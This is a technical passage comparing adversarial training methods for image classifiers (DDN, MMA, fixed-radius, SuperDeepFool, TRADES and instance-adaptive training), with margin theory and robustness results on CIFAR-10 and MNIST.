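When an image's margin is larger than the cap, the capped perturbation doesn't reach the decision boundary. For example, if the margin is 2.0 and the cap is 1.0, DDN finds a perturbation of about 2.0, and the cap shortens it to 1.0, which is only halfway to the boundary. The network therefore still classifies the perturbed image correctly, usually with a low loss.

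If DDN finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image and the network trains on that, according to Ding and colleagues' comparison of DDN training with their own method. Oddly, an image that is too hard to attack therefore gets no perturbation, while one with a margin just above the cap gets the maximum. This probably matters little in practice, because DDN succeeded on at least 99.6% of images within 100 iterations in the 2018 tests. Over that many iterations, growth of 5% per iteration could take the perturbation's length from 1 to more than 130, far larger than any possible change to a CIFAR-10 image.

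The table shows how these cases differ from fixed-radius training in a simple model. DDN training has a cap of 1, and fixed-radius training uses a radius of 1. The classifier has two classes and a flat boundary, and it gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵ᵈ), where d is the distance from the boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side. The factor 5 is arbitrary and determines how fast the classifier's confidence grows with distance. The last row shows what would happen if the attack had failed on the image with margin 2.0.

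| Image | Perturbation in DDN training | Loss in DDN training | Loss in fixed-radius training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, 0.1 past the boundary | about 0 | 0.97 | 5.50 |
| Margin 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 4.02 |
| Margin 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Margin 2.0, failed attack | 0 | below 0.0001 | 0.007 |

The two methods treat the image with margin 2.0 identically unless the attack fails. They differ for the images near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Fixed-radius training moves the image with margin 0.2 a further 0.8 past the boundary and gives it nearly six times the loss it has in DDN training. The weight update grows by a smaller factor, because its strength depends on the probability of the wrong class, which is 0.50 in DDN training and 0.98 in fixed-radius training.

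DDN training with a cap of 1 is therefore close to fixed-radius training with a radius of 1, but it uses smaller perturbations for images near the boundary. These perturbations can grow during training. If an update raises an image's margin from 0.2 to 0.25, its next perturbation will be about 0.25, and this can continue until the margin reaches the cap. When two images of different classes are only 0.6 apart, training with a fixed radius of 0.5 imposes contradictory requirements on the network. DDN training avoids this contradiction if the boundary is halfway between the images, because each then gets a perturbation of 0.3.

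The method's results show roughly how common each case is. Rony and colleagues measured 89.0% clean accuracy and 39.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on the trained CIFAR-10 network. So about 11% of the test images were misclassified without any perturbation, 49% had a margin no larger than the cap, and the attacks found no adversarial example within the cap for the other 40%. Networks usually have larger margins on their training images, so the last group was probably larger during training. Even so, DDN training must have treated many images differently from fixed-radius training at the cap.

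### The recipe and the 2018 results

Rony and colleagues ran 100 DDN iterations on every image in each training step. On MNIST, they capped the perturbation norm at 2.4 and trained the small convolutional network that Carlini and Wagner had used. Training lasted 50 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.01 for the first 30 and 0.001 for the rest.

For CIFAR-10, they used a Wide ResNet with 28 layers, each ten times the standard width (WRN-28-10). They first trained it for 200 epochs on unaltered images, then for 30 epochs on DDN examples with perturbation size capped at 1. The second stage used a learning rate of 0.0008, the final rate of the first stage.

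The first stage was there to save time. DDN training needs about 101 gradient computations per image per epoch, including the one for the weight update, so the whole run needed 200 + 30 × 101, or about 3,200 per image. Using DDN for all 230 epochs would have needed about 23,000. Even with the shortcut, the run took about twice as much computation as 200 epochs of fixed-radius training with seven PGD steps, which needs 1,600.

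Rony and colleagues compared their networks with two downloaded from Mądry's research group. They attacked each network with Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and 1,000 iterations of DDN, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

| Dataset | Measure | Mądry and colleagues' network | DDN-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean accuracy | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 1.5 | 67.3% | 87.2% |
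| | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 2.0 | 38.6% | 74.8% |
| | Median distance | 1.83 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 1.0 | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| | Median distance | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The DDN-trained networks did better on every measure. Their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 was 11.5 points higher, and their clean accuracy was higher on both datasets. Standard training still gave higher clean accuracy. An undefended MNIST network of the same design had 99.4%, and undefended Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 reach about 95%.

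The robust accuracies have held up well under other attacks. A network trained with one attack can end up resisting only that attack, but the CIFAR-10 network was almost as accurate under Carlini-Wagner (67.9%) as under DDN (68.0%). Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later measured 67.5% with AutoAttack on 1,000 images.

Rony and colleagues also used the method in their entry to the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers could not see inside the networks. The entry came third among the robust models. Their code, as listed on Ecosyste.ms, includes a DDN-trained ResNeXt-50 network for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

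On MNIST, the cap of 2.4 may be too large for some images. Rony and colleagues found that some adversarial examples for the DDN-trained network had actually changed class, including a 0 that had become a 6. If such images also appear during training, the network has to learn them under their old labels, which is the problem Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described. A perturbation that just crosses the network's decision boundary can still look large to a person, especially once training has moved that boundary far from the image.

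### A comparison across two norms

The two sets of networks in the 2018 comparison were trained against different attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained theirs against ℓ∞ perturbations (Madry, 2018), with limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 levels on CIFAR-10. Rony and colleagues downloaded these networks from the group's public code pages, and the 87.3% clean accuracy matches the published figure for the ℓ∞ network. Ding and colleagues also used the group's public models, which they tested among the ℓ∞ models, and they tested the DDN-trained models among the ℓ2 models.

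However, the comparison reports robust accuracy only against ℓ2 attacks, and only the DDN-trained networks were trained on such attacks. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly over fewer than 254 of the 3,072 colour values, each value changes by more than 8 levels, which is more than Mądry and colleagues' training allowed. On MNIST, an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.5 exceeds the limit of 0.3 per pixel if it is spread evenly over fewer than 25 pixels.

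Under ℓ∞ attacks, the ranking on CIFAR-10 reverses, so each network is more robust than the other to the kind of perturbation it was trained on. Ding and colleagues measured 44.7% robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' network at 8/255, using repeated PGD attacks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured 29.6% for the DDN-trained network at the same limit, using AutoAttack. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD, and the second measurement used only 1,000 images, but these differences are unlikely to account for a gap of 15 points.

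The networks also differed in architecture and training schedule. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 34 layers, with five residual blocks (the network's repeated units) in each group where the DDN-trained network had four, and it handled the connections between groups differently. The extra size should, if anything, have helped Mądry and colleagues' network. The training schedule is more likely to have favoured DDN, at least in clean accuracy. The DDN-trained network spent 200 epochs on unaltered images and then only 30 on perturbed ones, at a learning rate so low that it may have kept much of what it had learned from the unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training from the beginning.

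In the MNIST comparison, the DDN-trained network had no separate stage on unaltered images, which removes one of these problems, but the difference in norms remains. The 2018 results show that DDN training can produce a network with good ℓ2 robustness and 89% clean accuracy, but not how much of the advantage came from giving each image its own perturbation size. Measuring this would require training a second WRN-28-10 with the same 200 clean epochs, followed by 30 epochs of PGD training at a fixed ℓ2 radius.

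### Training with SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues repeated the procedure with their own attack, SuperDeepFool, which usually finds shorter perturbations than DDN. They trained a WRN-28-10 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, fine-tuned it on minimum-norm examples, and compared it with Rony and colleagues' network. This comparison is closer than the one with Mądry and colleagues' network because both networks were trained for ℓ2 robustness.

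The new network had 90.8% clean accuracy, nearly two points more than the DDN-trained one. Images were also further from its decision boundary. The median distance was 1.01 against 0.73 when measured with SuperDeepFool, and 1.02 against 0.73 when measured with DDN. Two other attacks, FAB and ALMA, gave similar differences. FMN gave a median of 1.43 for both networks, but this is so much higher than the other attacks' medians that FMN probably missed many shorter perturbations.

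AutoAttack gave the following robust accuracies on 1,000 images.

| Attack limit | DDN-trained | SuperDeepFool-trained |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| ℓ2 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| ℓ2 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| ℓ∞ 6/255 | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% |
| ℓ∞ 10/255 | 17.6% | 25.4% |

The SuperDeepFool-trained network is ahead in every row, but at the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 its lead is only 0.6 points. With 1,000 images, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the two networks are practically equal there. The SuperDeepFool-trained network loses 11.6 points between ℓ2 radii of 0.4 and 0.5 but only 4.2 between 0.5 and 0.6, while the DDN-trained network loses 5 or 6 points at each step. Robust accuracy normally falls more smoothly than this, so one of the figures may be wrong.

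Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also measured input curvature, which describes how quickly the network's gradient changes as the image changes. They computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the image, and took its spectral norm, its strongest effect in any direction. They then divided this by the length of the gradient, which makes the measure independent of the scale of the network's output. The average was 74.0 for a standard network, 4.3 for the DDN-trained network and 1.7 for the SuperDeepFool-trained one.

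Lower curvature means a linear approximation of the network stays accurate over a greater distance. Attacks that rely on such approximations, including SuperDeepFool, should give better distance estimates, which would help training. The measurements fit earlier findings that more robust networks have lower curvature, but they do not show whether the lower curvature made this network more robust or was a by-product of its training.

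The more accurate attack is only one possible reason for the improvement. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues capped the perturbations at 2.6, which is close to Rony and colleagues' value for MNIST but far above the 1 that they used for CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned for 60 epochs instead of 30, with at most six iterations of SuperDeepFool per attack. The extra epochs did not necessarily require more computation, because SuperDeepFool averaged 46 gradient computations per image in tests on another adversarially trained network. At that rate, 60 epochs would take slightly fewer gradient computations than 30 epochs of DDN at 100 per image.

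The higher cap could increase the median distance by itself. With a cap of 2.6 instead of 1, the perturbation of an image with margin 2.0 reaches the boundary, and the update pushes the boundary further away. This mostly affects images that are already safe at a radius of 0.5, which would be consistent with a large gain in median distance and almost no gain in robust accuracy at that radius. The higher cap does not explain the gains of 5.0 and 6.7 points at radii of 0.3 and 0.4.

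The clean accuracy is the more surprising result, because larger perturbations usually lower it, yet the network with the higher cap kept more of it. That network reached 90.8%, compared with 94.7% for an undefended network in the same paper. Longer fine-tuning may have helped, or SuperDeepFool may have avoided some of the unnecessarily long perturbations that DDN produces when it misses the nearest point on the boundary. Training with DDN at a cap of 2.6 for 60 epochs would separate the effect of the attack from that of the cap and the schedule.

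## Max-margin training, which enlarges each sample's distance to the boundary

In December 2018, shortly after DDN appeared, Ding and colleagues published the first version of Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training. It is designed to increase the margin directly, whereas DDN training does so only indirectly.

### The objective

MMA training treats correctly and wrongly classified samples differently. It aims to minimise

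Σ max(0, d_max − d(θ, x, y)) over correctly classified samples + β · Σ L(θ, x, y) over misclassified samples.

Here d is the sample's margin, L is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, and β sets the balance between the two sums. The developer chooses the threshold d_max.

With a threshold of 1.0, an image with margin 0.2 adds 0.8 to the first sum, and increasing its margin lowers the sum by the same amount until the margin reaches 1.0. An image with a margin of 1.0 or more adds nothing. A misclassified image has no margin to enlarge, so the network only has to learn its correct class. If an update makes the network classify the image correctly, the image joins the first group.

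Reducing this objective by gradient descent requires computing how each margin changes with the network's weights. This is difficult because the margin is the solution of a minimisation problem and has no formula that the usual software can differentiate.

### Why lowering the loss at the boundary enlarges the margin

Let G be the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. Ding and colleagues call this the logit margin loss. It is negative where the network classifies correctly, positive where it does not, and zero on the decision boundary. Let δ* be the shortest successful perturbation of a sample x, so x + δ* lies on the boundary and the length of δ* is the margin.

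Suppose that a small weight update lowers G at x + δ* from 0 to −0.1. That point is now on the correct side, so the boundary has moved outwards. The distance it has moved depends on how steeply G rises there. If G rises by 5 per unit of distance, the boundary has moved by 0.1/5 = 0.02, and a margin of 0.20 has become 0.22. If G rises by 10 per unit, the gain is only 0.01. For the ℓ2 norm, the general formula is

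∇_θ d = − ∇_θ G(θ, x + δ*) / ‖∇_x G(θ, x + δ*)‖.

The numerator is the gradient of G with respect to the weights, with δ* held fixed, and the denominator is the steepness of G with respect to the image. The minus sign means that the weight change that lowers G at δ* fastest is also the one that enlarges the margin fastest. (Ding and colleagues' printed statement of the result leaves out the minus sign, but their proof implies it.)

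The formula requires G and the norm to be twice differentiable near δ*, and a certain matrix of derivatives to have full rank. These conditions ensure that the nearest boundary point moves smoothly as the weights change. The nearest point must also be unique. If an image is 0.30 from the boundary with one wrong class and 0.30 from the boundary with another in a different direction, moving the first boundary away does not increase the margin, because the second is still 0.30 away.

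ReLU networks don't satisfy the smoothness condition because their logits are piecewise linear, and the ℓ∞ norm isn't smooth either. For these networks, Ding and colleagues proved the weaker result that, if δ* is unique, some direction of weight change lowers the loss at δ* and thereby increases the margin. This supports the method but doesn't give the rate at which the margin increases.

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended the formula to every ℓp norm, including ℓ∞, by changing only the denominator. For ℓ∞, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in G's gradient with respect to the image, because an attacker who may change every colour value by t can raise G by t times that sum. The extension requires G to be differentiable only near the boundary point. A ReLU network usually meets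 this milder condition away from the points where its gradient changes abruptly.

Xu and colleagues also pointed out that MMA training does not follow the margin's gradient exactly, because it lowers the loss at δ* and ignores the denominator. This changes only the length of the step for a single image, but in a batch it also changes how much each image influences the update. If G rises by 5 per unit of distance for one image and by 10 for another, the exact formula gives the first image twice the weight of the second, while MMA training weights them equally.

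### The soft boundary

Ding and colleagues did not train on G directly because they found its gradient unstable. G depends on whichever wrong class has the highest logit, and near a tie that class can change from one step to the next. They replaced the maximum with a smooth version:

S = log(Σ exp(Z_i)) − Z_y, where i runs over the wrong classes.

S, the soft logit margin loss, is never smaller than G. With K classes, it is larger by at most log(K − 1), which is 2.20 for ten classes. MMA training looks for the nearest point where S is zero.

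At every point on the soft boundary, Σ exp(Z_i) = exp(Z_y), where the sum is over the wrong classes. The network's probability for the correct class is exp(Z_y) divided by the total for all classes, so it equals 1/2. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, which is log 2, or about 0.693.

The adversarial loss in MMA training is therefore the same for an image with margin 0.01 as for one with margin 0.9. Its value does not measure how robust the network has become, and only its gradient matters. The gradient of cross-entropy is always the gradient of S multiplied by the total probability of the wrong classes, which is 1/2 here, so training can use ordinary cross-entropy and still move the weights in the direction that lowers S.

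The soft boundary almost coincides with the true one when only one wrong class has a substantial probability. The gap is largest when many wrong classes are about equally probable. If all nine wrong classes are tied at the soft boundary, each has a probability of 1/18, and the correct class, at 1/2, is still nine times as probable as any of them. DDN would perturb such an image further, until another class was as probable as the correct one. The distance to the soft boundary is never greater than the true margin, so MMA training enlarges a lower bound on the margin. If the network classifies an image correctly but gives the correct class a probability below 1/2, the image is already past the soft boundary, so its shortest perturbation is zero.

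Xu and colleagues used the same smoothing in their method, DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training), but added a temperature that controls how closely it follows the maximum. MMA training corresponds to a temperature of 1. Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 5, which limits the correct class's lead at the soft boundary to at most 0.44, compared with 2.20 in MMA training.

### Finding the perturbation and training on it

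MMA training needs an estimate of δ* for every correctly classified image in each batch. Ding and colleagues obtained it with a modified PGD attack that they call AN-PGD, for Adaptive Norm PGD. The training algorithm stores one perturbation length for each training image, and the attack starts from that length:

1. Run PGD with the stored length as the radius, which gives a perturbation δ₁.
2. Keep the direction of δ₁ and look for the boundary along it. If δ₁ has crossed the boundary, search between zero and its length. Otherwise, search between its length and a fixed maximum.
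3. Halve the search interval repeatedly (bisection) to find where the loss S crosses zero.
4. Return the perturbation of that length, and store the length for the next time the image comes up.

Suppose the stored length is 0.5 and the boundary lies 0.34 away in the direction PGD finds. Bisection tries 0.25, which is too short, then 0.375, which is too long, then 0.3125, and so on. After ten halvings, the interval is about 0.0005 wide. Each test uses the network's output but no gradients, so it takes much less computation than a PGD step.

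The stored length matters because the point PGD searches for is the nearest boundary point only if the radius equals the margin. At a larger radius, the most damaging direction may lead to a class whose boundary is further away, and bisection cannot correct this because it changes only the perturbation's length. The margin usually changes little from one epoch to the next, so the last measurement is a good guess at the right radius. Ding and colleagues noted that DDN or another minimum-norm attack could replace AN-PGD without any other change to the method.

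The loss for the weight update also includes a term for unaltered images:

Max-margin training minimizes a weighted sum of two terms. The first, with weight 1/3, is the clean loss L(x) summed over all samples. The second, with weight 2/3, adds the loss L(x + δ*) over correctly classified samples whose distance d to the boundary is less than d_max to the clean loss L(x) over misclassified samples, where δ* is the smallest perturbation that moves x to the boundary.

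Ding and colleagues added the first sum because, without it, the loss surface around the images became so flat that PGD had trouble finding δ*. For a correctly classified image with a margin below the threshold, one third of the weight goes to the original image and two thirds to the boundary point. A misclassified image appears in two of the sums, so its unperturbed version gets full weight. An image whose margin exceeds the threshold is also left unperturbed but gets only one third of the weight, so it still helps the network learn its class but no longer moves the boundary outwards.

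### What a fixed radius does to the margin

The same reasoning explains fixed-radius training. Let ρ be the highest value of G within radius ε of an image before a weight update. Before the update, the nearest point where G reaches ρ is at distance ε. If the update lowers the highest value within the radius, G no longer reaches ρ there, so the nearest such point must now be more than ε away.

Whether that helps the margin depends on the sign of ρ. When ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is negative, and an attacker moving outwards from the image reaches the level ρ before the boundary. The distance to that level is then a lower bound on the margin, and training raises it. When ε is larger than the margin, ρ is positive and the level ρ lies beyond the boundary, so training raises an upper bound and the margin can still shrink. A successful update necessarily enlarges the margin itself only when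 ε equals the margin, which makes ρ zero.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. An attacker can move an image only to the right. Before the update, G is 5(δ − 0.2), so the margin is 0.2. The table shows two possible updates. The first lowers the loss at a radius of 0.5, and the second lowers it at a radius of 0.1.

| | G at 0.1 | G at 0.2 | G at 0.5 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
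| Before the update, G = 5(δ − 0.2) | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| After an update at radius 0.5, G = 2(δ − 0.1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| After an update at radius 0.1, G = 14(δ − 0.15) | −0.7 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 0.15 |

The first update lowers the highest loss within the radius from 1.5 to 0.8, which is the goal of fixed-radius training. It also raises the upper bound, because G now reaches 1.5 at a distance of 0.85 instead of 0.5. But it halves the margin by moving the boundary from 0.2 to 0.1. These changes happen because the network becomes less confident everywhere, including on the unaltered image, where G rises from −1 to −0.2.

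The second update also shrinks the margin, so the lower bound is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. The margin still cannot fall below 0.1 as long as the loss at radius 0.1 stays negative. The large radius provides no such floor. A useless network that gave both classes equal logits for every image would have G = 0 everywhere, which is well below 1.5.

Both updates raise G at 0.2, where the boundary was. MMA training is meant to lower the loss at this point, so neither update would further that aim.

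The theorem applies to one image at a time and only to updates that lower that image's loss. In practice, each update is a compromise between all the images in a batch. Xu and colleagues applied the margin formula to a real weight update to measure how fast the boundary moves relative to each image. They took two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one with standard and one with adversarial training, and ran a single iteration of fixed-radius training with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They then looked at the correctly classified images in that iteration's batch whose margins were below this radius. The boundary moved closer to the image in 28.8% of these cases on the standard network and 29.4% on the adversarially trained one.

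Raising an upper bound may account for some of these cases, but an update that helps one image can harm another. DyART's results give an idea of how common such conflicts are, because it minimises a decreasing function of the margins using the full gradient formula. On the standard network, for images with margins below 4/255, one iteration of DyART lowered the share with shrinking margins from 29.2% to 15.3%. An oversized radius cannot explain the remaining 15%, since DyART does not use one. These cases probably reflect conflicts between images, or conflicts with DyART's additional loss on unaltered images.

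### Does the exact gradient matter?

MMA training approximates both the distance to the boundary and the margin's gradient, and a later experiment suggests that the gradient should be approximated more carefully. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, compared DyART with an older method by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues that requires less computation. The older method estimates the margin from a linear approximation at the unaltered image, as DeepFool does in its first step, without finding a point on the boundary. Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the older method and trained a VGG-16, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with each version.

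Replacing the linear estimate with FAB, a much more accurate attack, did not help. None of the extended versions exceeded 0.13% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, although one reached 49.3% under a single PGD-type attack, which suggests that its apparent robustness came from defeating that attack. DyART reached 33.2% under AutoAttack, which Brooks and colleagues suspected was due to its more accurate margin gradient. DyART's clean accuracy was only 72.8%, compared with 89.2% for standard training.

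The experiment does not fully isolate the gradient's effect, because DyART combines several changes and Brooks and colleagues did not test all the others together without the gradient formula. Still, the result fits the theory, in which the distance only determines how much a sample counts, while the gradient at the boundary determines which way the boundary moves.

### Small margins and large radii in the original experiments

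Ding and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction about small margins by tracking 500 CIFAR-10 training images through two training runs. One network used MMA training with an ℓ2 threshold of 3.0, and the other used a fixed ℓ2 radius of 2.5. After each epoch, they measured the margins with 1,000 iterations of DDN. Almost all the margins were near zero at the start, and both methods enlarged them on average. But at the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 under fixed-radius training, compared with 20.4% under MMA training. Fixed-radius training had also pushed some margins above 2.5, further than its objective required. Ding and colleagues concluded that it fails to enlarge the margins of hard images and enlarges those of easy ones more than necessary.

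Part of this difference probably comes from clean accuracy. Misclassified images would fall into the lowest group, because DDN gives them perturbations of almost zero. On the test set, the fixed-radius network misclassified 34.8% of unaltered images and the MMA network 17.9%, a gap of 17 points, about the same as the gap in the histograms. The extra images in the lowest group under fixed-radius training may therefore mostly be ones that the network misclassified even without a perturbation. The radius was also five times the usual ℓ2 test radius of 0.5, so the experiment shows what happens when a fixed radius is far too large for many images.

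Training with an ℓ∞ radius of 24/255 from the start failed, giving 10.9% clean accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. When Ding and colleagues instead increased the radius steadily from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, the network reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. They used the theorem to explain the difference. A radius that starts small stays below most margins as they grow, so training raises lower bounds on the margins, whereas a radius of 24/255 at the start exceeds nearly every margin.

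The theorem permits the margins to shrink, but it does not explain why the whole network should become useless. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) comes closer, with a proof that adversarial training with a large enough radius turns a linear model into a constant classifier, which gives the same answer for every input. The reasoning is short for two equally common classes and a linear score w·x + b, if one ignores the limits on valid pixel values. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower each sample's score for its correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w. The average score for the correct class under attack is then

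½ w·(μ₁ − μ₂) − ε‖w‖₁,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average images of the two classes. If ε is at least half the largest difference between μ₁ and μ₂ in any colour value, this is zero or negative for every choice of w. Because the logistic loss is convex, the average loss then cannot fall below log 2, and setting w and b to zero achieves exactly that. The best response to the attacker is to ignore the image.

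Better solutions exist for a deep network than for a linear one, as the 58.4% shows, but training from a random start may not find them. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found the same failure on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture, the optimiser and the PGD settings did not prevent it, but starting from a network already trained adversarially at a smaller radius did. Training a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and then for five more epochs at 16/255 gave 75% clean accuracy and 32% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 87% and 18% for a network trained only at 8/255. A network taken from 8/255 to 32/255 also learned, but its clean accuracy fell to 33%.

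Starting from the weights of a network with standard training did not help. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' explanation, since a standard network's margins are tiny and a large radius exceeds them all. Shaeiri and colleagues preferred an explanation based on optimisation. They found that for large radii, the loss was no longer convex along the straight line from random initial weights to the final weights, which may make good solutions hard to reach by gradient descent. Gradually increasing the radius would fix the problem under either explanation, so these experiments don't show which is correct.

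MMA training stores a separate perturbation length for each image. This length starts small and grows only as the image's margin does, so raising d_max does not force a large perturbation on an image still close to the boundary. With d_max at 32/255, well above the radius at which fixed-radius training had failed, MMA training still produced a network with 84.4% clean accuracy.

### The CIFAR-10 results

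Ding and colleagues measured each network's robust accuracy with ten PGD attacks from random starts, plus the adversarial images those attacks produced against the other networks in the comparison. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed. Their CIFAR-10 networks were WRN-28-4s, which are narrower than the WRN-28-10 in the DDN experiments.

The table also includes TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses one radius for all images but splits the loss into two parts, one for classifying the unaltered image correctly and one for keeping the prediction the same everywhere within that radius. The last column averages clean accuracy and robust accuracy at eight radii from 4/255 to 32/255.

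| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, d_max 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 26.9% |
| MMA, d_max 20/255 | 86.6% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 29.8% | 16.6% | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| MMA, d_max 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 1.6% | 27.3% |
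| Fixed radius 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% | 7.0% | 28.3% |
| Fixed radius 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Growing radius to 16/255 | 70.7% | 59.4% | 47.0% | 33.6% | 21.7% | 6.5% | 28.4% |
| Growing radius to 24/255 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 32.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% | 26.5% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 33.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 30.5% |

The choice of d_max matters much less than the choice of a fixed radius. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, while doubling the fixed radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by 16 points. A developer who doesn't know how large an attacker's perturbations will be therefore risks less with MMA training.

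At the standard test radius of 8/255, MMA training had only a small advantage over fixed-radius training. With d_max at 20/255, it gained 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 0.4 points of robust accuracy over training at a fixed radius of 8/255. It gained more at larger test radii, such as 4 points at 16/255, where both networks misclassified most images. Even the small lead at 8/255 disappeared under better attacks. Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the network with d_max at 32/255 from 47.2% to below 42%.

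TRADES beat MMA training by nearly 6 points at 8/255, with about the same clean accuracy as the MMA network with the highest d_max. The comparison favours TRADES somewhat, because the TRADES figures appear to come from Zhang and colleagues' published network, which was deeper and two and a half times as wide. But TRADES shows that a method can do well on average across many attack sizes without fitting the radius to each image.

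### MMA and DDN training compared

Both methods train on the nearest misclassified point that an attack can find, and they differ mostly in how they treat the other samples. The table compares them with the DDN cap and the MMA threshold both set to 1. The fractions are the weights in the loss.

| Sample | DDN training | MMA training |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | image with a perturbation near zero | unaltered image, full weight |
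| Margin 0.2 | image with a perturbation of about 0.2 | 1/3 unaltered image, 2/3 image with a perturbation of about 0.2 |
| Margin 2.0 | image with a perturbation of 1.0, short of the boundary | 1/3 unaltered image only |
| Attack finds nothing | unaltered image, full weight | 1/3 unaltered image only |

In an appendix, Ding and colleagues stressed the last two rows. MMA training treats a sample as having a very large margin when the attack on it fails, so the sample drops out of the adversarial part of the loss, just as a sample with margin 2.0 does. This avoids the odd jump in DDN training, where the perturbation goes from its maximum to zero when the attack fails.

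MMA training also has a jump at the threshold. The loss at an image's boundary point has a weight of 2/3 when the image's margin is 0.99, but this term disappears when the margin is 1.01. An image near the threshold may therefore move in and out of the adversarial part of the loss from one epoch to the next. DDN training changes more gradually at its cap, because an image slightly beyond the cap still gets a perturbation that takes it almost to the boundary.

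AN-PGD works with any norm that PGD does, unlike DDN. MMA training also starts from random weights, whereas Rony and colleagues first trained on unaltered images for CIFAR-10.

Ding and colleagues tested the DDN-trained network alongside their own ℓ2 networks, using the same combination of attacks as before.

| Training method | Clean | ℓ2 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, cap 1 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 39.0% | 16.6% | 5.0% |
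| MMA, d_max 1 | 88.0% | 66.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% | 4.7% |
| MMA, d_max 3 | 82.1% | 64.2% | 46.4% | 30.2% | 17.9% |
| Fixed radius 0.5 | 89.1% | 65.6% | 33.2% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| Fixed radius 1.0 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 46.1% | 26.1% | 11.9% |

With the same limit of 1, DDN and MMA training gave nearly the same results. DDN training was ahead by about a point in most columns, but its network had roughly six times as many parameters, so the comparison does not favour either method. The differences in how the two methods treat distant images and failed attacks seem to matter little.

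The DDN-trained network led by 11.5 points at a radius of 0.5 in the 2018 comparison, which included no fixed-radius network trained against ℓ2 attacks. At the same radius, the DDN-trained network led by 0.9 points over a smaller network that was trained with a fixed ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and was equally accurate on unaltered images. At a radius of 1.0, which the smaller network had not been trained to withstand, the lead was nearly 6 points. Most of the 11.5-point lead therefore probably came from training in the same norm as the test, and little of it from giving each image its own perturbation size.

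## Other rules for giving each sample its own radius

DDN and MMA training both search for the nearest boundary point each time they use an image. Other methods skip this search. Some store a radius for each image and adjust it slightly depending on whether PGD fools the network, while others stop PGD early or calculate a radius from the network's output. These other methods all use ℓ∞ perturbations, so radii below are in levels of 1/255.

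### Instance adaptive training

Balaji and colleagues' method, instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), stores one radius ε for each training image. Each epoch, it tests whether that radius should change by a fixed amount γ:

1. Attack the image with PGD at radius ε + γ. If the network still classifies it correctly, the candidate radius is ε + γ.
2. Otherwise, attack it at radius ε. If the network classifies it correctly, the candidate is ε.
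3. Otherwise, the candidate is ε − γ.

The new radius is a weighted average of the old one and the candidate:

ε_new = (1 − β) · ε_old + β · candidate.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, γ was 1.9 levels and β was 0.1, so a radius could change by at most 0.19 levels per epoch. The algorithm then runs PGD again at the new radius and trains on the resulting image. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, the algorithm trains on that image instead, as MMA training does.

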